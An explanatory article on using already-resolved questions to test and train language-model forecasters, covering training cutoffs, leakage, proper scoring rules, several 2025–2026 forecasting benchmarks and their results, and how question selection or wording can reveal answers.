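# Using Already-Resolved Past Cases to Train and Test AI Models

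## What does it mean to test or train a model on questions that have already been answered?

Backtesting means judging a forecaster by its predictions of events that have already happened. The tester picks a past date, gives the forecaster only information that was available on that date, asks for a prediction and compares it with the recorded outcome. Economists and investors have long tested statistical models and trading rules this way. Since about 2020, researchers have applied the method to language models, which learn from large collections of text and are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They use it to measure how well a model forecasts and to train it to forecast better. Backtesting is also called pastcasting, hindcasting, retrodiction and retrospective forecasting.

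Developers use questions that have already been answered because a forecast made today can't be scored until the outcome is known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls a test on open questions the gold standard, but such a test can take months or years. A developer who wants to compare five versions of a model this week cannot wait for next year's election. The delay is a bigger problem for training, which takes thousands of forecasts with known answers. *ForecastQA* (Jin, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) describes those answers as obtainable only "in the future".

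### One question and its dates

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) introduces FABench, a set of 287 past questions for testing forecasting agents, which are language models that can search for and read documents before they answer. One question, posed as of 1 July 2026, is whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed 0.6%, the figure first published for the first quarter. The question's resolution rule, which names the source that determines the answer, specifies the 13 August release from the Office for National Statistics (ONS). Growth was 0.4%, according to Investment Week's *'Resilient' UK economy registers 0.4% growth in GDP in Q2 2026* (2026), so the answer was no.

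The question is now a *resolved case*, meaning a question about the world whose outcome is on record. Its *forecast date*, written t0, is 1 July 2026, and a forecaster may use only information published before then. Its *resolution date*, when the outcome became known, is 13 August. The 43 days between the two are the *horizon*.

The relevant date is when information came out, not when the events it describes happened. By 1 July, all the economic activity in the second quarter had taken place, but the estimate had not been published, so the question was still open.

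The rule also has to specify which figure counts. On 30 September the ONS's *GDP quarterly national accounts, UK* (2026) raised the estimate of second-quarter growth to 0.5% and lowered the estimate for 2025 by 0.1 percentage points. This doesn't change the answer, because the question is about the first estimate. But someone who built the backtest in October and copied the background figures from the current tables would give the forecaster a number for 2025 that the ONS had not published by 1 July.

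A language model also has a *training cutoff*, written T, which is the date its training text ends, according to its developer. Because a question resolves after the forecast date, T can fall before both dates, between them, or after both.

| Position of the training cutoff | Example for the GDP question | What the training text may contain |
|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast date | 30 April 2026 | Nothing that a forecaster on 1 July lacked |
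| Between forecast date and resolution date | 31 July 2026 | News from July, but not the outcome |
| After the resolution date | 30 September 2026 | The 0.4% figure itself |

A clean backtest needs a model whose training cutoff comes before the forecast date. If the forecast is dated 1 July and the question resolves in August or September, a model with a 31 July cutoff cannot have the outcome in its training data. But it has an extra month of news, so comparing it with people who forecast on 1 July would be unfair to them. With a 30 September cutoff, a correct answer may be simple recall.

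All of this assumes that the stated cutoff is accurate. Paleka and colleagues warn that developers publish cutoffs to tell users where a model's answers become unreliable, not as a guarantee. The release date is a firmer limit, because a model's weights (the numbers set during training) generally stay fixed after release. OpenAI gives April 2026 as the cutoff for GPT-6 Astra, one of the models that Wang and colleagues tested. If that date is accurate, the model's training data did not include the answer to the GDP question, which the ONS announced in August. But OpenAI released the model in September, so the release date cannot rule out that the model was trained on the answer.

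The order of the dates also limits how far ahead a model can forecast in a clean backtest. The forecast date must come after the training cutoff, T, and the outcome must be known before the test begins, so the forecast horizon cannot exceed the time since the cutoff. If a laboratory tests a model in December 2026 and the model's cutoff is June 2026, the horizon can be at most about six months. Clean ten-year questions would require a cutoff at least ten years before the test. The only way to get such a cutoff in a modern system is to build a *point-in-time model*, a language model whose training text all predates a chosen date.

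### Waiting for the answer

The alternative to a backtest is a *live evaluation*, which collects forecasts on questions that are still open and scores them as the answers arrive. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) evaluated twelve language models this way on 31 yes-or-no questions. The questions came from a tournament held from October 2023 to January 2024 on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The experimenters put each question to each model three times, starting within 48 hours of its opening. They then compared the models' combined forecast with the median forecast of the tournament's human participants, who numbered 925 in all. The models' training text could not have contained the outcomes, because nobody knew them when the models made their forecasts.

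They found no statistically significant difference between the crowd of models and the crowd of people. This is weak evidence that the two were equally good, because a fairly large difference could go undetected with only 31 questions. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism in *ForecastBench*. Those 31 questions also took three months. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported a backtest of their system on 914 already-resolved questions in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, which appeared in the same month as the tournament study.

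Karger and colleagues made live evaluation continuous with ForecastBench, which issues 1,000 questions every two weeks. Those built from data series have horizons from 7 days to 10 years. To avoid waiting for prediction-market questions to resolve, the organisers provisionally score each forecast on them by its squared distance from the previous day's human crowd forecast. A model that is right where the crowd is wrong will therefore score badly until the question resolves. Wang and colleagues stress that live tests also make it hard to compare this year's model with last year's, because systems that enter at different times answer different questions.

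Karger and colleagues object to backtests for several reasons. First, a fixed set of past questions becomes useless for new models whose cutoffs are later than the resolution dates. Stated cutoffs may also be wrong, and later training that turns a raw model into a product can add newer knowledge. Finally, developers have a financial interest in high scores, and anyone can look up the answers to a backtest. Wang and colleagues address the first problem by automating question writing so they can produce a new set for a later forecast date whenever the old one expires. This does not solve the problem of misreported cutoffs unless the new forecast date also falls after the model's release.

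### How to score a probability

Live or not, most of these tests ask for a probability, and a single outcome cannot show that a probability was right or wrong. If a forecaster gives 70% and the event fails to happen, that was supposed to occur three times in ten. Testers therefore average a penalty over many questions. The most common one goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, who worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a scale for weather forecasts. With f for the forecast probability and y for the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), the *Brier score* over N questions is

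BS = (1/N) Σ (f − y)²

and lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. On the GDP question, where the answer was no, a forecast of 0.2 would have scored 0.04.

Honesty is the best policy under this score. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is p and reports f. The expected score is

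p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = f² − 2pf + p
= (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when f = p and positive otherwise. The second term is 0.21 for an event with a true probability of 70%, so even a perfect forecaster would average 0.21 on such questions. Comparing a Brier score from a set of near-certainties with one from a set of coin-flips therefore reveals little about skill.

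Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule *strictly proper* when reporting one's real belief is the single best strategy. Some plausible-looking rules fail this test, such as the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports f, the expected penalty is p + f(1 − 2p). This is a straight line in f, so anyone who thinks the event more likely than not does best to report 100%. With p = 0.7, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.42, while a report of certainty has one of only 0.30. Such a rule distorts the ranking in a test, and would do more harm in training by pushing the model towards false certainty.

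Some researchers prefer the *logarithmic score*, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Gneiting credits it to Good in 1952 and calls it the ignorance score. It is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does. With natural logarithms, if the event happens, the penalty is 0.36 for a forecast of 0.7, 0.69 for a forecast of 0.5 and 4.6 for a forecast of 0.01. The penalty for a forecast of zero is infinite, whereas the Brier penalty on one question never exceeds 1.

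Few people have any feeling for squared probabilities. For this reason Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed the *Brier Index*:

BI = 100 × (1 − √BS)

Higher scores are better on this scale. A constant forecast of 0.5 scores 50, perfect foresight scores 100, and a Brier score of 0.09 converts to 70. The index is not the percentage of correct answers. A forecaster who gives 51% to everything that happens and 49% to everything that does not is on the right side every time but scores only 51.

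Taking the square root means the index is not strictly proper, which its inventors missed at first; they corrected the oversight in March 2026. On a single question, the index depends only on the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so forecasters can improve their expected score by exaggerating. The problem nearly disappears over many questions. In the inventors' example with ten independent questions, the best report is already very close to the honest one. Testers do have to average the Brier scores before taking the square root. If a forecaster gives 0.7 to two events and one of them happens, the mean Brier score is 0.29 and the index is 46. Averaging the two separate indices, 70 and 30, would give 50.

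Someone who acts on forecasts may also want to know whether the forecaster is *calibrated*, meaning that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. To measure this, Wang and colleagues sort forecasts into ten bins by stated probability and calculate the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. In FABench, Claude Opus 5.5 came within one index point of GPT-6 Astra, but its average gap was 0.110, compared with 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra.

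### The market as a yardstick

A forecaster's score is hard to interpret without another forecaster's score on the same questions. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 is easy to beat, especially when most answers fall on one side. In an earlier set of 300 questions that Wang and colleagues posed in March 2026, only 22% resolved yes, and a forecaster who answered 22% every time would have reached an index of 58.4 without knowing anything about the individual questions.

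A better comparison is the *market baseline*. On a prediction market such as Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a forecast of about 70%. The price must come from the forecast date, because an hour after the announcement it just reflects the outcome. Wang and colleagues use the last price in Polymarket's history before t0, recorded less than a minute earlier. Forecasting sites without real-money trading provide a similar baseline by pooling their users' forecasts. On the test questions of Halawi and colleagues, such crowd forecasts scored 0.149, the researchers' own system scored 0.179, and the best language model without access to news scored 0.208.

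Only 54 of the 287 FABench questions have a matching prediction market to compare a model against, because traders bet on what interests them. Another problem is what Paleka and colleagues call piggybacking, where a model finds the market's forecast in its search and matches human performance by copying it. FABench blocks prediction-market sites for this reason.

### From time series to language models

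Forecasters who work with series of numbers have run such tests for decades and call them out-of-sample tests. The researcher hides the last stretch of a series, fits a model to the rest and forecasts the hidden part. Tashman (2000), in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, reviewed the choices involved. One is whether to make every forecast from the same date (a fixed origin) or to move the date forward and repeat the test (a rolling origin). For single series, Tashman recommended rolling origins and several test periods. The advice also applies to language models. The first release of FABench has only one forecast date, 1 July 2026, so its results depend on what happened to follow that date, a limitation its makers acknowledge.

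Economists often call such tests "pseudo-out-of-sample" because the outcomes already existed. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2012) doubted that they were even a good way to compare models, because methods that use the full sample are simpler and more compelling. That objection seems unlikely to apply to language models, because their full sample includes news reports of the answers.

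In finance, investors test trading rules on past prices, but the financial records used in such tests may have been revised since. Paleka and colleagues note that in 2002 the energy company Enron drastically restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and that many databases no longer show the original numbers. A trading rule tested on those databases would use figures that no investor had at the time. The revised GDP figures are a milder example of the same problem.

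Jin and colleagues applied the method to questions in ordinary language. They paid online workers to write 10,392 questions from news articles, gave each question a date, and let models read only articles from before that date. Their best model chose the right answer 60.1% of the time, about 19 percentage points below people. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, found many of those questions ambiguous or nonsensical, and objected that the human participants had answered after the events had happened. Their own dataset, Autocast, takes 6,707 questions from forecasting tournaments, where people had recorded their forecasts at the time, and adds over 200 gigabytes of news sorted by date. On yes-or-no questions, the best model was right 65% of the time and the human crowd 92%. The crowd figure uses the last forecast before each question closed,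 when much of the relevant news was already out, so it somewhat overstates human foresight.

Autocast's test questions, which resolve between mid-2021 and mid-2022, soon became too old to test newer models reliably. *AutoCast++* (2023), which presents a retrieval system for the same questions, left out newer language models that might have done better because their training text from after mid-2021 could contain the answers. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues used newer test questions, from June 2023 onwards. Their system, which searches the news, reasons about what it finds and combines several forecasts, performed almost as well as the crowd. By 2026, the leading agents in FABench performed as well as the market on the questions that had one.

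### Testing, training and what can go wrong

Testing a model on past questions means scoring its forecasts against the known outcomes, while training also uses those scores to change the model. Zou and colleagues noted that a model can practise on past events if its training text stops before they happened. People can't do the same with an event like the collapse of the Soviet Union, because they already know how it ended and can't estimate afresh how likely it looked in 1980. Halawi and colleagues had a model reason its way to forecasts on older questions, kept the outputs that beat the human crowd, and trained a new model on them. They then tested the whole system on newer questions.

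Training and testing a model on resolved questions requires a *time split*, a division of the questions by date. The random split that machine-learning researchers normally use fails for forecasts because a model can learn about test questions from training questions. In an example from Zou and colleagues, a model trained on "Will President Biden pass the stimulus?" has learned something about the test question "Will Trump win the 2020 election?". Halawi and colleagues split their questions at 1 June 2023. All 3,762 training questions had resolved before that date, and all 914 test questions opened on or after it. They discarded any question that opened before the date and resolved on or after it.

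That pair of election questions is an example of *leakage*, called lookahead bias in finance, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the forecast by any route. The training text may contain the outcome, or the wording of a question may hint at it. A web page from June may have a sidebar with August's headlines. Any of these can raise the model's score without improving its skill.

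Even a backtest without any leakage can suffer from *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases used to train or test a model and the cases people later use it for. The model's score may then be accurate for the test questions but not for those later cases. Zou and colleagues measured some of this shift within their own data, where social questions made up 12.6% of the training set and 28.2% of the test set, possibly because of the Covid-19 pandemic.

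## How is a test on past questions built, and what have such tests found?

Wang and colleagues gave a language-model agent the forecast date, 1 July 2026, and had it search release calendars published before that date for figures due after it. The question about UK growth came from one of these calendar entries. Official statistics, central-bank decisions and company earnings suit this method because their publishers fix the schedule and the definitions in advance. One-off events such as drug approvals and product launches are harder to find, so the agent also searched earlier news, and the researchers added questions that people were already betting on at Polymarket.

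A template then turned the GDP release into a yes-or-no question. A builder who already knew that growth had come in at 0.4% might let that result influence the choice of threshold, so FABench uses a fixed rule. For official statistics, the threshold is the latest first-published value available before the forecast date, which in this case was 0.6%. A second agent, with no web access, checked that the question had one clear answer, was still open on 1 July and contained no later information. Agents drafted 292 questions. Wang and colleagues discarded 31 and left out seven that had not resolved, then added 33 from Polymarket to the remaining 254.

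The forecasting agent receives the question, some background, the resolution rule, a search tool and a page-reading tool. Half of each list of search results comes from an archive of about 20 million English news pages captured between September 2025 and the forecast date, plus 684 Wikipedia articles as they stood before that date. The other half comes from the live web, and a separate language model withholds any page that seems to contain information from after the forecast date. The agent may make up to 100 searches and page reads. It must then return a probability that growth will exceed 0.6%, as well as a point forecast of growth and a short rationale, neither of which counts towards the score.

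The agent never sees the outcome, which comes from the ONS's first release and is kept on file with a link and a quotation. Each forecast is then given a Brier score. The process can be quick. For example, the agents completed 584 forecasts in one six-hour stretch.

### Where the evidence comes from

Most backtests from 2025 and 2026 share these stages. They differ mainly in how they reconstruct what a forecaster could have read on a past date, since today's web no longer shows it.

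One solution is to collect the documents before anyone knows the answer. *Bench to the Future*, which Wildman, Bosse and colleagues published in 2025, and its 2026 successor, BTF-2, use web pages crawled while the questions were still open. Every agent searches the same store of pages, so researchers can rerun the test on new models. But Wang and colleagues point out that such a set has to be planned before the period it covers, and that an agent pursuing an unexpected line of inquiry may find nothing in the store. The search tool also uses today's Google to rank the old pages, so their order can reflect later events.

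Tao, Li and Fan (2026) also freeze the search ranking in *FORECASTGYM*. Starting on 14 September 2026, they sent queries about 150 open prediction-market questions to four commercial search services every two days and stored what each service returned. Once the questions had resolved, models read the stored results in order and made a forecast at each step. A separate model had planned the queries, so all the forecasters read the same material and any difference between them came from how they used it. The forecasters cannot do their own searching, though, which is a large part of what forecasting agents do in practice.

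A test can also use an archive built for other purposes. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly snapshots of Reddit from January 2024 to January 2026, with about 18.3 million posts and comments from 20 forums. A snapshot stays the same even if users later edit or delete their posts. The agent answers 216 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, reading only material posted before the forecast date. That date is the day before the market closed or 31 January 2026, whichever came first.

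With this design, researchers can choose any forecast date the archive covers, even if they didn't plan for it in advance. But the evidence is less broad, because Reddit is a better source on sport than on, say, company filings. The makers also kept only questions for which earlier posts strongly supported the eventual answer, so the set is easier to research than a random sample of markets.

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replays the period from 24 December 2025 to late March 2026 day by day. The simulation starts with 330 questions and about 7.1 million news articles. The agent can search, submit forecasts and revise them. When it gives the command to move to the next day, it receives that day's news and the answers to any newly resolved questions. The simulation can therefore test whether an agent changes its forecasts when the news changes and whether it learns from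 its mistakes. However, agents decide which questions to work on and when, so their scores partly reflect how they manage their time. Qwen3.6 Plus, for example, submitted forecasts on only 36.7% of the questions.

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes that choice by setting between three and ten forecast dates for each Polymarket event. The number is roughly the square root of the days available, so an event with 25 usable days gets five. Every model forecasts on the same dates from the same archive of 18.8 million news articles, so readers can compare models at the same moment and follow each one as an event unfolds. But the archive holds only news, so the agents can't consult a regulator's website or a live data page. Of the 1,568 events, 230 are for testing and the rest are for training.

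Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, search the live web through a filter. A language model inspects every search result and page, and removes anything that carries a date after the forecast date or gives away the answer. The filter has to know the answer to recognise it. FABench's reviewer sees neither the question nor the answer and judges only whether the text was public before the forecast date. Wang and colleagues argue that this is safer, because a filter that knows the outcome may remove an honest early prediction just because it came true.

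Filtered web search gives agents the widest choice of sources, including company and regulator pages that news archives tend to miss. However, nobody can repeat the test exactly because search results change, and the test's integrity depends on an imperfect filter. FABench limits the risk by combining filtered web search with an archive. Its researchers can also turn off web search to measure how well agents do with the archive alone.

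Chai and colleagues measured their filter's effect by running five models on 61 past questions with and without it. With the filter on, scores fell by 25 to 37 points on a 100-point scale. Most of the drop is probably because the models could no longer look up the answers, though some may be because the filter removed legitimate pages by mistake.

They also compared filtered scores with one week of results from FutureX, a live forecasting leaderboard, in May 2026, and found a correlation of 0.92 across 11 runs. Those runs came from just five systems, and runs of the same system shared one live score, so the result shows only that the backtest put the five systems in roughly the right order.

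### What the agents gain from searching

In all of these tests that compare forecasts with and without documents, the documents usually help. In FABench, searching raised the Brier Index of all eight models, by 3.4 points on average. In Forecast-Dojo, it improved the Brier scores of all 12 models. Hindcast tested fairly small models with freely downloadable weights, and searching improved the Brier scores of eight out of nine. Qwen3-32B had the largest relative gain there, improving from 0.234 to 0.179.

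Without documents, some models forecast barely better than chance. In Forecast-Dojo, models without tools scored about 0.769 on average (lower is better), while spreading the probability evenly over the possible outcomes would have scored 0.771. With tools, they averaged 0.670 over the first third of an event's forecast dates and 0.606 over the last third. Scores improved most between dates when more new evidence had appeared.

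The best FABench agents could still improve a lot. Five models lead with scores of 57 to 58 on the Brier Index, and GPT-6 Astra is first at 58.4. About 62% of the questions resolved yes, so a forecaster who answered 62% every time would have scored 51.5. GPT-6 Astra's score is equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.173, which is 31% lower than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

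An agent's gain from searching depended more on how much it read than on what the model already knew. Across the eight models, the number of pages read per question had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the gain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest without tools, at 55.0, but it read less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points. Kimi K3 read almost seven pages per question and gained 5.8 points. With only eight models, this doesn't prove that making Claude read more would have helped, but that would be easy to try.

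Wang and colleagues traced some of the forecasts, including one on whether the Bank of Korea would hold its interest rate at 2.5% in July. Models without tools put the chance of a hold at 60% to 83%, apparently because the bank had held many times before. The documents showed a split vote at the previous meeting, hints from the governor and rising inflation. After reading them, every model put the chance of a hold at 30% or lower, and the bank raised the rate.

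Searching can't help a model when everyone who wrote the documents it finds was wrong. The models gave a 72% to 99% chance that Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend, in line with the industry forecasts they had found. It took $43.1 million, less than any published forecast. Overall, searching improved the forecasts on 41 questions from worse than a coin-flip forecast to better, and did the reverse on 11. On another 76, the forecasts were worse than a coin flip with or without searching.

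Searching sometimes misleads models. Many of Hindcast's entertainment questions ask whether a particular song will top the Billboard chart that week. Most songs don't, and a model with no documents usually answers no. The agents that searched found fans on Reddit who were excited about the new release, and treated that excitement as evidence. Across eight models in total, searching reduced the number of correct answers by 31 on entertainment questions but increased it by 16 on sport.

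On the 232 agent-written questions in an earlier FABench set, posed as of 1 March 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 54.1 without tools, 52.6 with the archive and 53.6 with screened web search, so tools don't always help. The same model gained more than four points with tools on the July set. The cause of the difference is unclear, because the earlier run limited agents to 20 tool calls per question and used an earlier version of the software.

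FutureSim also found that agents are slow to revise their forecasts. GPT 5.5, the best agent, finished the simulation with the right answer as its top choice on about 25% of questions. When Goel and colleagues asked it about each question separately, one day before the answer came out, it got 31% right. The same news had been available during the simulation, but the agent had not made full use of it. In another experiment, they started all the agents from the weakest agent's forecasts. The stronger agents improved on those forecasts but never did as well as they had on their own.

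Letting an agent keep notes doesn't solve this. In Forecast-Dojo, a notebook carried from one date to the next cut the cost of the five proprietary models by a median of 24%, but it improved the Brier scores of only six of the 12 models tested.

### Why the scores are on different scales

The best score in Forecast-Dojo is 0.546, by GPT-5.6 Sol with a notebook. On FABench's yes-or-no questions, a Brier score of 0.546 would be far worse than answering 0.5 every time. In Forecast-Dojo it's a good score, because 190 of the 230 test events have more than two possible outcomes and Ye and colleagues add up the squared errors over all of them:

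B = Σ (pₖ − yₖ)²

Here pₖ is the probability given to outcome k, and yₖ is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. The result ranges from 0 to 2.

The same probability can get different penalties, depending on the scoring formula and the number of possible outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to the outcome that happens. On a yes-or-no question in FABench, the penalty is 0.6² = 0.36. Forecast-Dojo's formula counts the same error twice, once for yes and once for no, giving 0.72. If there are four outcomes and the forecaster divides the other 60% equally among the three that don't happen, the penalty is 0.36 + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48.

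The score for knowing nothing also depends on the number of outcomes. Equal probabilities over K outcomes score 1 − 1/K, which is 0.5 for two outcomes, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. Dividing an agent's score by this baseline gives a rough sense of scale. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.546 in Forecast-Dojo, 29% below the baseline of 0.771, and GPT-6 Astra scored 31% below the baseline in FABench. These similar percentages don't mean the two agents are equally good, because one set of questions may be harder.

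FutureSim uses a different scale. It has no list of options, so agents name up to five possible answers themselves and give each a probability. The score is 1 minus the sum of squared errors, and higher is better. An agent that gives 20% to the right answer and 60% to a wrong one gets 1 − (0.8² + 0.6²) = 0, the same score as offering no forecast. In their standard set-ups, the freely downloadable models scored below zero.

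### Level with the market or behind it?

Three of these tests systematically compare agents with prediction markets, and their results conflict. In FABench, six of the eight models finished between 1.8 index points below the market and 2.7 above it. In Forecast-Dojo and ForecastGym, every model trailed the market. The tests differ in several ways that could explain the conflict.

| | FABench | Forecast-Dojo | ForecastGym |
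|---|---|---|---|
| Questions compared | 54 | 230 events | 144 |
| Trading required | No minimum volume | Regular trading on most days | Mix of busy and quiet markets |
| Time of forecast | Once, at a median of 62 days ahead across the full set | Three or more dates, up to two days before the close | Every two days, on questions closing within two weeks |
| Evidence | News archive and screened web | News archive | Stored search results |
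| Best agent | 2.7 index points above the market | 0.546, market 0.498 | 0.217, market 0.176 |

Thin trading is probably part of the explanation, since a price that few people have tried to correct should be easier to match. Half of the 33 questions that FABench took from Polymarket drew less than about $10,400 in total bets, and one drew $732. For yes-or-no events, Forecast-Dojo required at least six trades and 200 shares a day on 80% of days. But it also used the market's price history to select events, which could bias the comparison in either direction.

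The gap between agents and the market also depends on when they forecast. In the first third of a Forecast-Dojo event, the average agent with tools but no notebook scored 0.670 and the market 0.597, a gap of 0.073. By the last third, the agents had improved to 0.606 and the market to 0.438, and the gap had more than doubled. FABench collects one forecast, usually many weeks ahead, when traders may not know much more than anyone else.

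Traders can also use information that the agents never see. Tao and colleagues had one of their models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, diagnose the cases in which the models trailed the market badly. In its diagnoses, public facts missing from the agents' documents accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as facts that the agents had read but misjudged. Gemini had access to the outcomes, which may have made the missing facts look easier to find than they were. For one album, every search service returned forecasts of 46,000 first-week sales or fewer, while the market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000. On standard sports bets, where the relevant information is widely published, the agents came within 0.004 of the market.

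Better models are a less convincing explanation. FABench tested newer models than Forecast-Dojo did, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was in FABench's leading group, still trailed the market in ForecastGym, scoring 0.220 to the market's 0.176. GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released after ForecastGym's questions had resolved, also trailed the market, scoring 0.208.

FABench's sample is also small, and it includes 21 agent-written questions that Wang and colleagues matched to Polymarket contracts. For 19 of these, the contract had a different source for the answer or a different rule about postponements, so the market forecast was for a slightly different question.

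The best agents can probably match ordinary markets, including many with little trading, several weeks before an event, but they probably can't match busy markets close to the event. On the few FutureSim questions with a matching market, GPT 5.5 did better than Polymarket on the Super Bowl, even though people had traded $700 million on it, and worse on the Grammys and a British by-election, but these are too few events to settle the matter.

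### Question sets expire

A set of past questions can quickly become unsuitable for testing new models, once their training data include the answers. FutureSim's questions had all resolved by 28 March 2026, and Forecast-Dojo's test events had all closed by the end of May. The stated training cutoffs are April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5. FutureSim is therefore already unsuitable for a clean test of either model, while Forecast-Dojo is unsuitable for Claude Opus 5.5 and partly unsuitable for GPT-6 Astra.

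FABench's question writing is automated, so it can produce a new set for a later forecast date once enough events have resolved. The news archive must cover the new period, but Common Crawl, the organisation that collects the pages, gathers them continuously and without reference to any particular question. The 1 March set shows that the software works for more than one date. The process isn't fully automatic yet, since experts made the final choice of Polymarket questions for the July release, and agents wrote some of the other questions with the outcomes visible.

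Hindcast can also take new questions, but its archive ends in January 2026. Without newer snapshots, the gap between the last available post and the outcome would grow with each new question. The median gap is already 23 days. BTF-2 needs a new crawl, planned in advance, for every new period.

ForecastGym proposes regular batches of new questions that close within 14 days, and ranks a model only on batches that opened after the model's release. This rule is stricter than relying on a stated training cutoff. But a new model can't be ranked until a new batch opens and resolves, which brings back some of the delay that backtests were supposed to remove.

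Renewing the questions also makes progress harder to measure, because scores on different sets aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 61.8 on FABench's March questions from Polymarket, and GPT-6 Astra scored 58.4 in July. The March questions were so lopsided that always answering 22% would have scored 58.4 on them, so DeepSeek's higher score doesn't show that it is the better forecaster. To compare models from different years, researchers have to run both on the newer set, because the newer model may already have seen the answers to the older one. They can do this only if the older model's developer still offers it.

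## Can the choice of past questions give away their answers?

The choice of questions can give away the answers even if a tester writes new questions and keeps the answers out of the model's training data. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A backtest run in 2025 could include this question only because the answer was no, since she would not have turned 100 until April 2026. A forecaster who knows the date of the test can therefore answer no without knowing anything about her health.

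Other questions reveal that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because otherwise the traveller couldn't yet grade the forecast. In both cases the deadline falls after the test, so the test can include the question only if it was settled early, and only one of the two answers can be known before the deadline.

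To use this shortcut deliberately, a model has to know or guess the date of the test, which isn't hard. Wang and colleagues, for example, ran OpenAI's models inside the company's own coding tool, which includes the current date in the text it gives the models. A model could also learn the pattern in training if nearly all the training questions with distant deadlines resolved yes.

### What the deduction is worth

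Suppose a tester in January 2026 collects questions with a forecast date of 1 January 2025, each about an event with a 40% chance of happening by its deadline. Ninety questions have deadlines in 2025, and all of them have resolved, 36 as yes and 54 as no. Another 100 have deadlines at the end of 2034. Ten of these have resolved as yes because their events happened in 2025, and the other 90 are still open. The tester keeps all 100 resolved questions.

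A forecaster who honestly answers 40% every time has an average Brier score of 0.24 on the 90 ordinary questions and 0.6² = 0.36 on the ten that resolved early:

0.9 × 0.24 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.252

That is slightly worse than answering 50% to everything. A second forecaster also says 40% on the ordinary questions but says 100% whenever the deadline is 2034:

0.9 × 0.24 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.216

The first forecaster scores 49.8 on the Brier Index and the second scores 53.5. That 3.7-point difference is larger than the average gain from searching measured in FABench, even though the second forecaster has no more information about any of the events than the first.

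Paleka and colleagues looked for such questions in published datasets. The test questions of Halawi and colleagues resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, but some had much later deadlines, such as one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early and could be answered without forecasting. The share was at least 10% in the dataset from *PROPHET* (Tao, Bai and colleagues, 2025), which pairs prediction-market questions with news articles. The version they checked contained questions that had resolved by August 2024. A later version uses Polymarket questions that resolved in January 2025, so it still selects by resolution date rather than deadline.

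Even 3.8% of questions could matter. If forecasts made without using the giveaway averaged 40% on those questions, a system that spotted them all would improve its overall Brier score by about 0.014. That is nearly half of the 0.030 by which Halawi and colleagues' system trailed the human crowd. There is no evidence that Halawi's system did this, and Paleka and colleagues say they can't prove that the faults they found inflated any published result.

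### Questions written from news reports

Questions written after the event have a different problem. Journalists mostly report things that happened, so questions based on their articles tend to be about things that happened too. For *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) built Daily Oracle this way, a dataset of 31,510 questions based on news from 2020 to 2024. Each day, a language model wrote yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about six articles. To balance the answers, the researchers told it to write one question with the answer yes and one with the answer no. A model then graded every question on seven criteria, including whether it leaked information, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 13 out of 14 points.

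Many of the questions still give away their answers. One asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. A sensible forecaster would have put the chance near zero before the event, but nobody would have thought to ask the question then. Anyone who knows that it comes from a news report should therefore answer yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset is too specific in this way, though they call that judgement subjective.

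Questions written so that the answer is no can be just as revealing. One asks whether the main prosecution witness in the New York hush-money trial will be "someone other than Michael Cohen". A multiple-choice question asks where the second known human case of bird flu in the US will appear, which reveals that there will be a second case.

To measure how much a question's wording gives away its answer, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021, on the earlier questions and tested it on later ones. It had no documents to consult and no information about the events. It was right more than 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, where always giving the same answer would score 50%. On multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%, it reached up to 80%. The same method scored only 55% on questions from Metaculus and 59% on questions from Manifold,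 another forecasting site.

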